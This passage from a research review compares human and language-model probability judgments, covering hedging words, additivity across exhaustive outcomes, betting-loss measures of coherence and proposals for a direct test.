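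| Scenario | Outcomes | Numbers, weak to strong evidence | Words, weak to strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political award | 2 | 9.9 to 10.5 | 10.3 to 12.4 |
| Profession | 2 | 10.0 to 10.5 | 11.3 to 12.0 |
| Senate race | 3 | 11.5 to 12.6 | 16.9 to 19.2 |
| Suspects | 4 | 13.2 to 13.2 | 19.4 to 21.5 |

For numbers, a score of 10 means 100%. Verbal scores have no such benchmark, so it is more informative to compare the strong-evidence and weak-evidence versions of a scenario. If every gain in certainty about one candidate came with an equal loss for the other, the total would be the same in both versions. In the award scenario, the verbal total rose by 2.1 points and the numerical total by 0.6. Other ways of scoring the phrases gave nearly the same results.

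The numerical totals also rose slightly but reliably in both two-outcome scenarios, and in the profession scenario the difference between words and numbers was not significant. When students judged two outcomes in words, their certainty about one tended to fall as their certainty about the other rose, but by too little to keep the total constant. Windschitl then gave another 151 students a scenario with two suspects that made it especially clear that exactly one was guilty. All of them answered in words, and the total again rose with stronger evidence, from 10.2 to 12.0.

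These results don't contradict those of Wallsten and colleagues. Anything a person remembers in favour of the Monroe Doctrine coming first counts directly against the Republican Party coming first. But a politician's record of winning elections lowers her rival's chances only because there is a single award. Windschitl thinks people give less weight to this kind of indirect evidence.

### Knowing the rule

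A higher verbal total could still reflect how people use phrases, so Windschitl ran a second experiment with bets. He told 372 students about two people. Sally was either a politician or a journalist, and her description fitted both jobs. Pat was either an elementary school teacher or a librarian, and his description fitted neither. Some students chose between betting $5 on "Sally is a politician" and on "Pat is an elementary school teacher", while others chose between "Sally is a journalist" and "Pat is a librarian".

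A person whose probabilities are coherent cannot consider both statements about Sally more likely than the corresponding statements about Pat. She would need

P(politician) > P(teacher) and P(journalist) > P(librarian).

Adding the two inequalities would give 1 > 1, which is impossible, so students should have shown no overall preference for Sally across the two groups. But among those who bet before estimating any probabilities, 61% bet on Sally being a politician over Pat being a teacher, and 80% bet on Sally being a journalist over Pat being a librarian.

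Asking for numbers first made students less likely to bet on Sally. Overall, 70% of those who bet first chose her, compared with 58% of those who first estimated the chances of all four occupations. The difference was about as large among students whose probabilities for each person totalled exactly 100%, where 64% of those who bet first chose Sally, compared with 50% of those who gave numbers first.

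Windschitl concludes that estimating probabilities made students divide 100% between the two occupations and consider the evidence for both. In the first experiment, 79% of the students who answered in numbers gave two outcomes probabilities that totaled exactly 100%. Independent random errors would have scattered the totals around 100%, so many of these students probably knew that the probabilities should total 100% and made them do so. It may be that people can apply this rule when a question brings it to mind, while their sense of certainty about each outcome still doesn't follow it.

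The bets have another possible explanation, however. Budescu and Wallsten note that most people prefer to bet on precise odds rather than vague ones. The students had relevant information about Sally and almost none about Pat, so they may have preferred to bet on Sally because they felt better informed, even if their probabilities were coherent. Giving a number for every occupation could have weakened that preference by making Pat's odds seem less vague. The verbal totals aren't affected by this preference but depend on how people use the phrases, so the two experiments together support Windschitl's conclusion better than either does alone.

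An experiment by Redelmeier and colleagues, which used only numerical probabilities, shows that reminding people of the rule does not make their judgments agree across different lists. They asked 59 hospital doctors at Stanford about a young woman with abdominal pain, and told them all that she had only one condition, so their probabilities should total 100%. Half of the doctors assigned probabilities to gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The rest had a longer list that also named appendicitis and two other conditions. "None of the above" got an average of 50% on the short list. The same possibilities got 69% on the long list, where they were split between the three added conditions and "none of the above". The average probability of gastroenteritis fell from 31% on the short list to 16% on the long one.

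## What models' hedging words add up to

No published study appears to have asked a language model to describe in words how likely each of three or more exhaustive outcomes is, and then tested whether the probabilities add up. The nearest evidence comes from a few 2026 studies. Some asked models what hedging words mean or imply, and others looked at when models choose them. The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and companies have released stronger ones since.

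### Opposite words

In August 2026, Petridis and colleagues studied how models interpret hedging words, which may differ from how models use them. The researchers gave 19 models eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and asked which probability each one described, as a whole number from 0 to 100. The models ranged from small open ones, such as Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and each answered ten times per expression. The prompt stated that 0 means an event will definitely not happen, because some models had reversed the scale in early trials.

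The models agreed almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", and least on "possible". Their average for "possible" was about 51, compared with 37 for people. When a second prompt asked for a short explanation along with the number, most models gave steadier answers. But several, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, varied more on "possible" than before while hardly varying on other words. Petridis and colleagues suspect that explaining the answer brings out the word's two meanings, but they did not test this. If they are right, one model's total for three "possible" outcomes could change from one conversation to the next.

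Explanations also produced plain mistakes. GPT-5.4-nano reversed the scale in one trial and put "impossible" at 90. GPT-OSS-20B put "almost certain" at 1 because it estimated how often the text of the prompt would occur. Anyone who builds a table of word meanings from a model's answers needs to check for errors like these before adding up the values.

The researchers then added the average numbers for four pairs of opposite words.

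| Pair | Total for 19 models | Total for people |
|---|---|---|
| "Impossible" and "certain" | 99.9 | 98 |
| "Very unlikely" and "very likely" | 95.7 | 93 |
| "Improbable" and "probable" | 91.3 | 84 |
| "Unlikely" and "likely" | 95.7 | 85 |

All the totals are below 100, which Petridis and colleagues call "subadditivity". Individual models differ a good deal. For "unlikely" and "likely", the standard deviation across models was 5.4 points, so a model one standard deviation above the average would total about 101.

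The models' pair totals come closer to 100 than people's because the models gave higher numbers to both words. Each word had its own query, so the models weren't adjusting the numbers in a pair to total 100. Higher numbers bring the total closer to 100 with two outcomes, but can push it past 100 with three. As a rule of thumb, people put "likely" at 70 and "unlikely" at 15, so one "likely" and two "unlikely" outcomes total 100. If models put "likely" at 75, their pair total implies about 21 for "unlikely", and the same three words total about 116.

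The models received the words without context, so these totals are not judgments about an event. A coherent speaker also need not describe an event and its negation with opposite words. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance might call rain "likely" and a dry day "quite possible", because "unlikely" would suggest a chance well below 30%. The shortfall shows that "unlikely" is a poor match for the negation of "likely", not that the forecaster or a model holds conflicting beliefs. The comparison omits "possible", which causes the most trouble in longer lists, because it has no opposite among the eleven expressions.

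### From a number to a word and back

The third prompt began the test mentioned earlier, in which a model turns a number into a phrase and then, in a separate query, turns the phrase back into a number. If a model's table of meanings works in both directions, the final number should be close to the starting one. Each model made 150 of these round trips from 26 starting numbers.

Rounding makes some error unavoidable. The error is smallest when the k different numbers a model returns sit in the middle of k equal bands, each 100/k wide. A starting number is then a quarter of a band from the middle on average, so the average error is at least 25/k.

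| Model | Different numbers returned | Smallest possible error | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 2.1 | 27.7 |

A model that ignored the starting number and always returned 50 would be off by 25 on average. The four models that did worse were GPT-5.4-nano, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 14B and Mistral 7B. Mistral's results were statistically indistinguishable from random pairings of starting and final numbers.

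These errors limit what we can infer from a total. Suppose GPT-5.5 describes three outcomes, and its errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low. An average error of 4.5 points per word then puts the total off by about 4.5 × √3, or 8 points, so a total of 108 would be weak evidence that its judgments conflict. The same calculation gives 26 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. Both figures are rough, partly because the starting numbers covered the whole scale, while the probabilities of three exhaustive outcomes average only 33.

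GPT-5.4 also did well in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, a July 2026 study of nine models that tested only the step from numbers to words. In each scenario, the researchers gave the model 100 estimates of the probability of a single event, such as a flood, and asked it to choose one of seven phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". GPT-5.4 chose the same phrase in all ten repeats of every scenario. The midpoints of the published ranges for its phrases differed from the true values by 0.08 on average, and its overestimates and underestimates almost cancelled out. Most of the other models were off by 0.24 to 0.41.

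Given three probabilities that add up to one, GPT-5.4 would therefore probably return three phrases whose probabilities add up to roughly one. But a user who asks about a boiler supplies no probabilities, so the model has to judge how likely each cause is. Neither experiment tested whether those judgments would be consistent with each other.

### "Probably" and "not probably not"

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested models on probability words without converting the words into numbers. The July 2026 study used 14,320 prompts and 29 models, most of them open, along with Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. A typical prompt states that Savir is probably going to be at the party and asks whether it is true that Savir might be at the party. The prompts cover thirteen kinds of inference, ten valid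 and three invalid. Half of the basic question forms are negated, as in "Is it false that...?", which reverses the correct answer.

Many models favoured "yes" or "no" whatever the question. Qwen3 0.6B said "yes" to almost everything and still got 54.8% right. Hasan and colleagues therefore calculated each model's accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was "yes" and those where it was "no", and called the lower figure the model's "floor". Random guessing gives a floor of about 0.5, and always giving the same answer gives 0. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 0.5. Gemma 4 31B came first with 0.675, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 0.642. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.570.

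One of the thirteen inferences is a verbal version of the sum test for two outcomes. If Savir will probably come, then it is not probable that he won't. If "probable" means a chance above one half, calling both outcomes probable gives them a total above one. Across all the models, accuracy on this inference was 57.8%.

That figure is hard to interpret because the questions contain several negations. The simplest version asks whether it is true that "it is not probable that Savir will not be at the party", and the negated version asks whether this is false. Accuracy was 33.5 points higher on the affirmative questions, which works out at roughly 75% against 41%. Models had trouble with negation in the other inferences too. When a question began "Does it not follow that...?", they were right only 29% of the time. Some of the failures on the sum test may therefore come from difficulty parsing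 the negations. A version without them would say that Savir will probably come and ask whether he will probably stay away.

The inference is also valid only if "probably" means a probability of more than one half. Hasan and colleagues define it as at least one half. On that definition, a fair coin will probably land heads and will probably land tails, so the inference fails. It also fails for speakers who use the word for lower probabilities. The researchers accept that a competent reasoner could contest the inference. When the researchers left out this inference and one other disputed one, nine models still passed.

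Another benchmark item, which tests the invalid step from "might" to "probably", matters more for lists of three. Accuracy on it was only 44.7%. A model that accepts this step would go from the harmless answer that each of three boiler causes might be responsible to the incoherent answer that each probably is. However, the models' answers to this item depended largely on whether they favoured "yes" or "no" in general, so the low score may have little to do with how they interpret "might".

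All of these results come from quick answers. The researchers switched off reasoning in Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, set it to the lowest level in GPT-OSS, and scored the first "yes" or "no" in the reply. A model that reasons first might do better. It might also recognise the rule and still break it when it describes outcomes itself, much as Windschitl's students gave numbers that added up to 100% and then placed bets inconsistent with those numbers.

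### Whether a phrase keeps its meaning

A model's hedging phrases can be added up using the model's own meanings only if those meanings are stable. In May 2026, Liu and Cohan tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* with 11 sets of questions and 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The models answered in words, with at most one hedging phrase per sentence.

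To measure a model's confidence in a sentence, the researchers sampled 20 more answers to the same question. Another model judged whether each one contradicted the sentence, with a score x of 1 for a contradiction, 0.5 for an unclear case and 0 for agreement. The confidence is

1 − (x₁ + x₂ + ... + x₂₀)/20.

If 14 answers agree with the sentence, two are unclear and four contradict it, the confidence is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. Within one set of questions, a phrase's "marker internal confidence" is the average confidence of all the sentences in which the model uses it. This average does not depend on what the phrase means to people or on whether the answers are correct. Liu and Cohan then calculated seven measures of how stable and informative these averages are.

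| What the measure compares | Range across the 13 models |
|---|---|
| Average error when a phrase's value predicts confidence on new questions from the same set | 0.08 to 0.16 |
| The same error on a different set of questions | 0.12 to 0.29 |
| Spread of one phrase's values across sets, relative to their mean | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| Spread of different phrases' values within one set, relative to their mean | 0.08 to 0.29 |
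| Correlation between the rankings of phrases in different sets | 0.32 to 0.90 |
| Correlation between phrases' values and accuracy across sets | 0.07 to 0.70 |
| Correlation between phrases' values and how well the model's wording, as people read it, matches its confidence | −0.66 to 0.68 |

The second measure is a serious problem for the sum test. If a table of phrase meanings built from one set of questions is off by 0.2 for each phrase on another set, the total for three phrases could be off by as much as 0.6. The errors may well go in the same direction, since for most models the confidence behind a phrase tended to be higher on sets where the model was more accurate. Researchers would therefore need to build the table from the same kind of questions they use in the test.

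The fourth measure shows that the phrases lie close together. For Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the spread was 8% of the mean. If a model's phrases averaged 0.8, their standard deviation would be only about 0.06. The models' underlying confidence usually ranged from 0 to 1, so the phrases captured little of its variation.

Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order from set to set. But the researchers had counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase, and this explains much of the agreement. Without that category, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B.

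The models were also hedging answers they had chosen to give. A model that replies "possibly the fan" has picked the fan over the other causes and may give it a fairly high probability, say 0.7. In a full list, "possibly" can also describe a cause to which the model gives a much lower probability. Counting each "possibly" as 0.7 would give three such causes a total of 2.1, even if the model's probabilities add up to one.

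Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, built a table of phrase values by choosing the values that best predict which of a model's answers are right. For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, the value was 0.677 for "almost certain" (0.92 for people), 0.355 for "very likely" (0.853 for people) and 0 for "likely" (0.655 for people).

By this table, an answer that called one of two outcomes "almost certain" and the other "very likely" would total 1.03 and nearly pass the sum test, though few readers would find it coherent. With people's values for the two phrases, the total is 1.77. Duan and colleagues warn that the values of rare phrases are unstable, but they cite "likely" as a common one, so their warning does not explain why its value is zero. Such a table measures calibration, or how often the model is right when it uses a phrase, rather than coherence.

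### What a direct test would need

A direct test should start with outcomes that are clearly exhaustive, and the prompt should list them all and state that exactly one will happen. Some items could have probabilities that anyone can check, such as items based on the lists of 20 measurements that Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4. One list contains heights, so an exhaustive set of outcomes for the next height could be "below 90", "from 90 up to 105" and "105 or more". The list has 4, 10 and 6 heights in these intervals, so reasonable estimates are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

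A model can solve such items by counting, so other items, like the boiler fault, should require judgment. Each of these could have two versions, one with strong evidence for every outcome and one with weak evidence, as in Windschitl's experiments. If the total rises with the strength of the evidence, at least one version must fail the test on any table that gives each word one fixed value, so the researchers would not need to know which table is right.

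The test needs both separate and joint elicitation. In the separate version, each outcome gets its own conversation, so the model's answers about the other outcomes are not in its context. Each prompt still lists all the outcomes, because otherwise the answers might be based on different sets of alternatives. In the joint version, the model describes all the outcomes in one reply, with their order changed between trials. Comparing the two versions would show whether the model adjusts its words to each other when they appear in the same reply. Either version could use a fixed list of phrases, which is easier to score, or let the model choose its own, which is closer to ordinary use.

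Two tables then turn the words into numbers. For the first, the same version of the model gives a lowest, best and highest probability for each phrase, so that each phrase can be read as either a point or a range. The phrases should appear in sentences that the model cannot check, such as one about a stranger's pets, because Belem and colleagues found that models' own beliefs affect how they read a hedging word.

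The second table should come from readers. A starting point is the set of averages from Vogel and colleagues, which *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses to match phrases to a model's confidence and which can also turn phrases back into numbers. But general averages may not suit a particular list. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that people take a phrase to mean a higher probability when the consequences are severe, even for events that are equally common. A list of diagnoses that includes both a cold and a tumour could therefore pass on general averages but fail on the meanings readers give its phrases. Surveying readers about the same lists that the models described would be safer, and would also allow for phrases whose meaning changes with the number of outcomes.

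The researchers should also ask the model, in new conversations, to give a numerical probability for each outcome. Without these numbers, they could not tell whether the model's judgments conflict or its words are badly chosen.

Each question needs repeating, because some models change their wording from one attempt to the next. When Petridis and colleagues gave models the same number five times, GPT-5.4 nearly always chose the same phrase, while Gemma 4 8B used about three different ones. If the value of a phrase varies between attempts with a standard deviation of s, and the attempts are independent, the average total for n outcomes over r repeats has a standard error of

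s × √(n/r).

With s at 0.1 and three outcomes, this is 0.17 for a single attempt and 0.055 for ten. Repeating the same prompt can't show whether the result depends on the question's wording, so the test should also use several wordings. It should report each list's total as well as the overall average, because opposite errors can cancel in the average.

Finally, the test needs a rounding baseline, the range of totals that a coherent speaker with the same vocabulary could produce. Researchers can calculate it by taking many sets of probabilities that add up to one, replacing each probability with the nearest value in the model's table, and adding up the results. With the five-word vocabulary from the earlier example, worth 0.05, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the probabilities of the three height intervals round to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, a total of 0.9. Across all possible sets of three probabilities,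 the totals run from 0.6 to 1.25. If a model with this vocabulary scored 1.2, that would be no sign of incoherence, but rounding could not explain a total of 1.7 from words worth 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5.

Once noise and rounding are accounted for, different patterns of results would point to different causes.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Words and numbers both fail | The model's judgments conflict |
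| Numbers pass, but words fail on both tables | The model's phrases do not express its probabilities |
| Words pass on the model's table and fail on readers' | The wording misleads readers |
| Separate answers fail and joint answers pass | The model makes its answers fit only when it sees them together |

Interpreting the second pattern would require asking the model the follow-up question suggested earlier, whether each outcome is more likely than not. If a model has called three causes "possible" and answers no for all three, it probably did not use "possible" to mean a number near 0.5, and the total of 1.5 came from the table that converts words to numbers.

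## What models' numerical probabilities add up to

Researchers have tested models' numerical probabilities much more often than their hedging words, and all the experiments in this section used numbers. Most used probabilities the model stated, and one also used token probabilities. Depending on the model and the method, the probabilities for an exhaustive set of outcomes total almost exactly one, fall short by more than a quarter, or exceed it by a fifth.

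### Human-like errors in older models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models on 24 pairs of events. Half concerned the weather in England on a random day in 2025, such as "rainy" and "cold", and half concerned politics, such as Britain and Greece leaving the European Union. The models stated a probability for each event and for combinations of the two. Zhu and Griffiths then combined the answers into eight sums that should each equal zero. One was the four-part sum that Costello and Watts had used to test people. Another was

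P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B),

which is a version of the sum test. "Rainy" and "cold but not rainy" exclude each other and together make up "rainy or cold", so the two parts should total the whole.

This sum has one more positive term than negative ones. It comes out above zero when calculated from people's probability estimates, and sums with two extra positive terms miss zero by about twice as much. The models' errors grew in the same way with the number of extra positive terms. Larger models had smaller errors than smaller models from the same company, but none gave coherent probabilities.

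The Bayesian sampler accounts for this pattern because it pulls each estimate towards one half, and these pulls cancel only when a sum has as many positive terms as negative ones. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that learning to predict the next word leads models to do something similar. But they point out that answering 0.5 to every question would produce deviations like people's, so the pattern is evidence of a pull towards one half but not of any particular cause.

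*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) includes complementarity, the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1, among the rules for such tests. A pull towards one half would not change the total for two outcomes, but older models still failed this test. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) asked seven models how confident they were in claims with no settled answer and, in separate prompts, in the negations of those claims. The two percentages added up to less than 90 or more than 110 in 59% of GPT-4o's pairs and 94% of Llama 3's.

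The prompt may have contributed to the inconsistency, because it encouraged models to give moderate probabilities when they were unsure. A model following that advice could answer 60% to both a claim and its negation, even though the two probabilities should add up to 100%. Adding "Let's think step by step" made almost no difference, but that prompt also told the models to reply with only a score, so they may not have reasoned at all.

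### Three labels in separate questions

In September 2026, Li and colleagues tested two newer systems on lists of three outcomes. One was Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, with its reasoning switched off. The other was Jev, which the company TypeSafe built for automated decisions. Jev returns a probability instead of text, so its numbers are not stated probabilities in the usual sense. Of the 160 test items, 100 were pairs of sentences in which the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The other 60 were medical research questions with passages that supported a positive answer, a negative answer or neither.

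The system received each of the ten questions about an item in a separate request. Exactly one of the three labels is correct, so a coherent system's probabilities for "the label is X" must average 1/3 across the labels, and its probabilities for "the label is not X" must average 2/3. The table compares these targets with the averages over all items.

| Source of the numbers | "Is X" (target 0.333) | "Is not X" (target 0.667) | "Is Y or Z" (target 0.667) | Total for the three labels |
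|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.380 | 0.674 | 0.624 | 1.14 |
| Qwen, token probabilities | 0.238 | 0.498 | 0.435 | 0.71 |
| Qwen, stated probabilities | 0.342 | 0.713 | Not asked | 1.03 |

Jev's three probabilities added up to more than one on 159 of the 160 items. Chance variation cannot explain this, because Jev's answer changed by only 0.012 on average when the researchers repeated a question. Its probabilities for a label and its negation added up to 1.05. Jev mainly overrates statements that name a single label, and there is one such statement in that pair and three in the full list.

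People's probabilities also add up to nearer 1 with two outcomes than with three. The noise formula for people's totals, 1 + (n − 2)d for n outcomes, gives Jev's total of 1.14 for three outcomes if d is 0.14. With that value, "the label is Y or Z" should average 0.62, which is what Jev gave. "The label is not X" describes the same event, so it should also average 0.62, but Jev gave 0.67. A uniform pull towards one half therefore explains only part of Jev's behaviour.

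The errors were largest when Jev gave intermediate probabilities. When it gave a label a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the sum of its probabilities for the label and its negation differed from 1 by 0.14 on average. The average difference was only 0.02 when the label's probability was below 0.1 or above 0.9. A boiler fault with three plausible causes would fall into the 0.3 to 0.7 group.

### Why Qwen's total depends on the method

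Li and colleagues obtained the token probabilities by telling Qwen to answer "yes" or "no" and reading the probability of each word. Qwen leaned towards "no" whatever the question. It gave "no" the higher probability for both a label and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs, and "yes" for both in only four. For the label that the first sentence implied the second, the probability of "yes" averaged 0.11, and for its negation only 0.42.

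The total includes one answer per label, so a method that shifts the average answer by b shifts the total for three labels by 3b. Token probabilities had a b of −0.095, which lowered the total by 0.29. Stated probabilities had a b of +0.009, which raised it by 0.03. The errors were opposite because only the token-probability method biased Qwen towards "no" on single labels.

Probability given to words other than "yes" and "no" does not explain the low total. The researchers had already rescaled the two probabilities to sum to one for each question. When they dropped answers in which "yes" and "no" together had less than 80% of the probability, the average error for a label and its negation stayed at about 0.29.

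The stated total of 1.03 is close to one only because it averages two opposite errors. On the sentence pairs, Qwen's stated probability for a label was on average 0.030 below 1/3, so the three labels totalled 0.91 (95% interval 0.85 to 0.97). On the medical questions, it was 0.072 above 1/3, for a total of 1.22 (1.13 to 1.31). Testing only one of the datasets would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about the other.

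Qwen's stated probabilities were also coarse, with 0.05 and 0.95 making up 70% of its answers. If a model used only these two values, its probabilities for an item would total 1.05 when it gave 0.95 to one label, 1.95 when it gave 0.95 to two, and 0.15 when it gave 0.95 to none. Its average total would be 1.22 if it gave 0.95 to two labels on about one item in five and to one label on the rest. The average would be 0.91 if it gave 0.95 to no label on about one item in six and to one label on the rest. These shares are only illustrative because Qwen also used other values, but they show that the average can be near one even when a few totals are far from it.

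### The answers GPT-5 could see

Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, found almost no error in GPT-5's answers. They repeated an experiment in which Americans judged, shortly before the 2020 election, how likely Joe Biden and Donald Trump were to win various states. GPT-5 answered 553 times, each time playing one of the original participants, with that person's age, gender, education and home state.

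The two candidates' probabilities of winning a state should add up to 1. GPT-5's totals were off by 0.00004 on average, and people's by 0.248. GPT-5 answered in whole percentages, so at most seven of its 1,659 pairs can have added up to anything other than 100%. Two states have four possible combinations of winners, and GPT-5's total for the four was off by 0.001, compared with 1.25 for people.

The researchers asked one question per prompt but kept the seven most recent questions and answers in the context. The first six questions covered both candidates' chances in three states, so when GPT-5 estimated the second candidate's chance in a state, its answer for the first was still available, and it only had to subtract that number from 100. This is closer to joint than to separate elicitation. Access to earlier answers does not guarantee a total near 100, though, since people also judged both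 candidates in the same block of questions.

It is less clear that visible answers explain the four-outcome result. Those questions came later, in random order within blocks, so GPT-5 may have seen only some of the related answers. By then it could no longer see most of its answers about single states, and its new answers often conflicted with them. In 18.8% of its judgments about two states together, GPT-5 rated the combination more likely than one of its parts, which is like saying Biden was more likely to win both Ohio and Missouri than to win Missouri. People made this mistake in 58.5% of cases.

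GPT-5's answers agreed with recent ones and conflicted with older ones, as we would expect if it had fitted its numbers to the answers it could see. The experiment by Imannezhad and colleagues can't confirm this because they did not vary how many answers stayed in view. They did rule out knowledge of the election result as the explanation, since GPT-5's two-outcome totals were no worse when they asked about the 2028 election with unnamed candidates.

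### Betting losses across fourteen questions

Andrews and Sarkar asked every question in a new conversation, so the model could not see its earlier answers. They showed a model a stock's returns over 60 days and asked it to state probabilities for the next day's return, which they divided into four ranges. The 14 questions covered every combination of one, two or three ranges. They tested 15 models on 100 pairs of stock and date.

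Their measure is the guaranteed betting loss described earlier, which they compute with a linear program, a standard method for finding the best value of a quantity under linear limits. Let p_i be the probability the model gives event i, and let M_ij be 1 if event i happens when the return falls in range j, and 0 otherwise. An opponent places a bet b_i on each event, with a negative number for a bet against it. If the return falls in range j, the opponent's profit is

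Σ_i b_i (M_ij − p_i).

The program finds the bets that maximize the smallest of these profits, with their total size, Σ|b_i|, capped at one. In the earlier example, a model assigned probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to their combination. The opponent buys a third of a ticket on each range and sells a third of a ticket on the combination. The payouts cancel whatever the return is, and the opponent keeps (0.8167 − 0.4000 − 0.3833)/3, or about 0.011.

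The average loss ran from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. A loss of ℓ means that some coherent set of probabilities lies within ℓ of every answer, so the probabilities for the four ranges add up to within 4ℓ of one. GPT-OSS-120B's totals missed one by at most 0.008 on average, even though it gave each answer without access to its other answers. For Mistral the limit is 0.8, which is too loose to be useful.

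Newer models are not always more coherent. GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025, had a lower loss than several newer models in the test, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Models with lower losses tended to forecast more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but the differences in accuracy were small. Average squared errors ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, while losses differed by a factor of almost 100.

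### Linked events and irrelevant details

Even GPT-OSS-120B did worse when the events had more logical connections. Andrews and Sarkar asked it about two stocks, first separately and then with 16 added questions about the two together, such as whether both would fall sharply. The added questions raised the loss by 0.0024, more than the entire loss in the basic experiment. Since extra questions cannot lower the loss, Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of equal size. The loss was higher in sets where the joint events added up to one of the single events than in sets without that link, by about 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days.

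Irrelevant notes from the user raised the loss by as much as ten times. One of the worst said that the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. The note came with every question, so it suggested 70% for each of four ranges that exclude each other. If a coherent model moved its answers a fraction w of the way towards 0.7, its total for the four ranges would be

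(1 − w) + 4 × 0.7w = 1 + 1.8w.

Moving only 5% of the way would give a total of 1.09. This could also explain why "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" raised the loss, but it can't explain why a note about having had coffee that morning also did.

The loss fell when the prompt gave the number of past returns in each range, but rose considerably when the prompt told the model to count them itself and then adjust the result. Adding recent news headlines about the company also raised the loss. Averaging several replies to the same question helped little, because 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five attempts. Its errors came more from the questions' content and wording than from chance.

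### Questions asked together

The loss almost disappeared when GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions in one reply, leaving about as much error as rounding would cause. Asking about an event and its complement together also lowered the loss. Pairing events without such a close logical link raised it, so answering two questions at once is not enough. The benefit seems to depend on the questions making it clear that particular answers constrain each other.

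In newer models, judging statements separately rather than together makes only a small difference. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on short character sketches, followed by statements that did or did not fit the character. One sketch described a keen hiker and birdwatcher, and one statement said that this person drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. That combination can't be more likely than truck driving alone. The probability of the combination minus that of its unlikely part was 2.3 to 3.4 points higher when the models judged the statements separately than when they judged them together. These differences were reliable but below the 5 points Jhang had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest.

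When Li and colleagues sent Jev all ten questions about an item in one request rather than separately, its answers changed by 0.0116 on average. Repeating a request changed them by 0.0118, so Jev evidently did not adjust its answers to each other. Its probabilities do total one when a single question asks which of three labels applies, because it then divides one unit of probability among them. But the probability it gave a label in that question differed by 0.09 on average from its answer to the corresponding yes-or-no question.

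*Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) found larger conflicts of this kind between questions, although each question's probabilities totalled one. Joy asked Jev and Laya, an open decision model, to sort texts such as customer requests into broad categories and, in a separate question, to choose among all the specific labels. The probabilities of the labels within a category should total the probability of that category. Making the two sets of answers agree would require moving 22% to 35% of Jev's probability between categories, depending on the dataset, and 42% to 69% of Laya's.

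The labels may explain part of this, since some of the specific ones were cryptic abbreviations. But the result resembles what happened with the Stanford doctors, whose estimate for the same diagnosis halved when they saw a longer list. In both cases, the probabilities within each list total 100% but are inconsistent between lists.

### Unknown causes and the law of total probability

Some questions depend on a cause that the model must work out first. For example, the chance that a textile plant will close may depend on whether the newspaper reporting it is careful or careless. The law of total probability requires

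P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X given z),

where X is the event, z stands for each possible cause in turn, and the causes form an exhaustive set. In one item from Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, the paper has a 0.258 chance of being careful. The plant's chance of closing is 0.114 if the paper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall chance is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 0.307.

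In October 2026, Potash asked seven current models for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation and compared each model's direct answer for X with the value implied by its other answers. He measured the gap in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The last column of the table covers simpler checks, in which the probabilities of the possible causes, or of an event and its negation, should add up to 1.

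| Model | Average gap (log-odds) | Correlation between gap and error | Median distance of totals from one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.003 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.000 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.010 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.020 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.010 |

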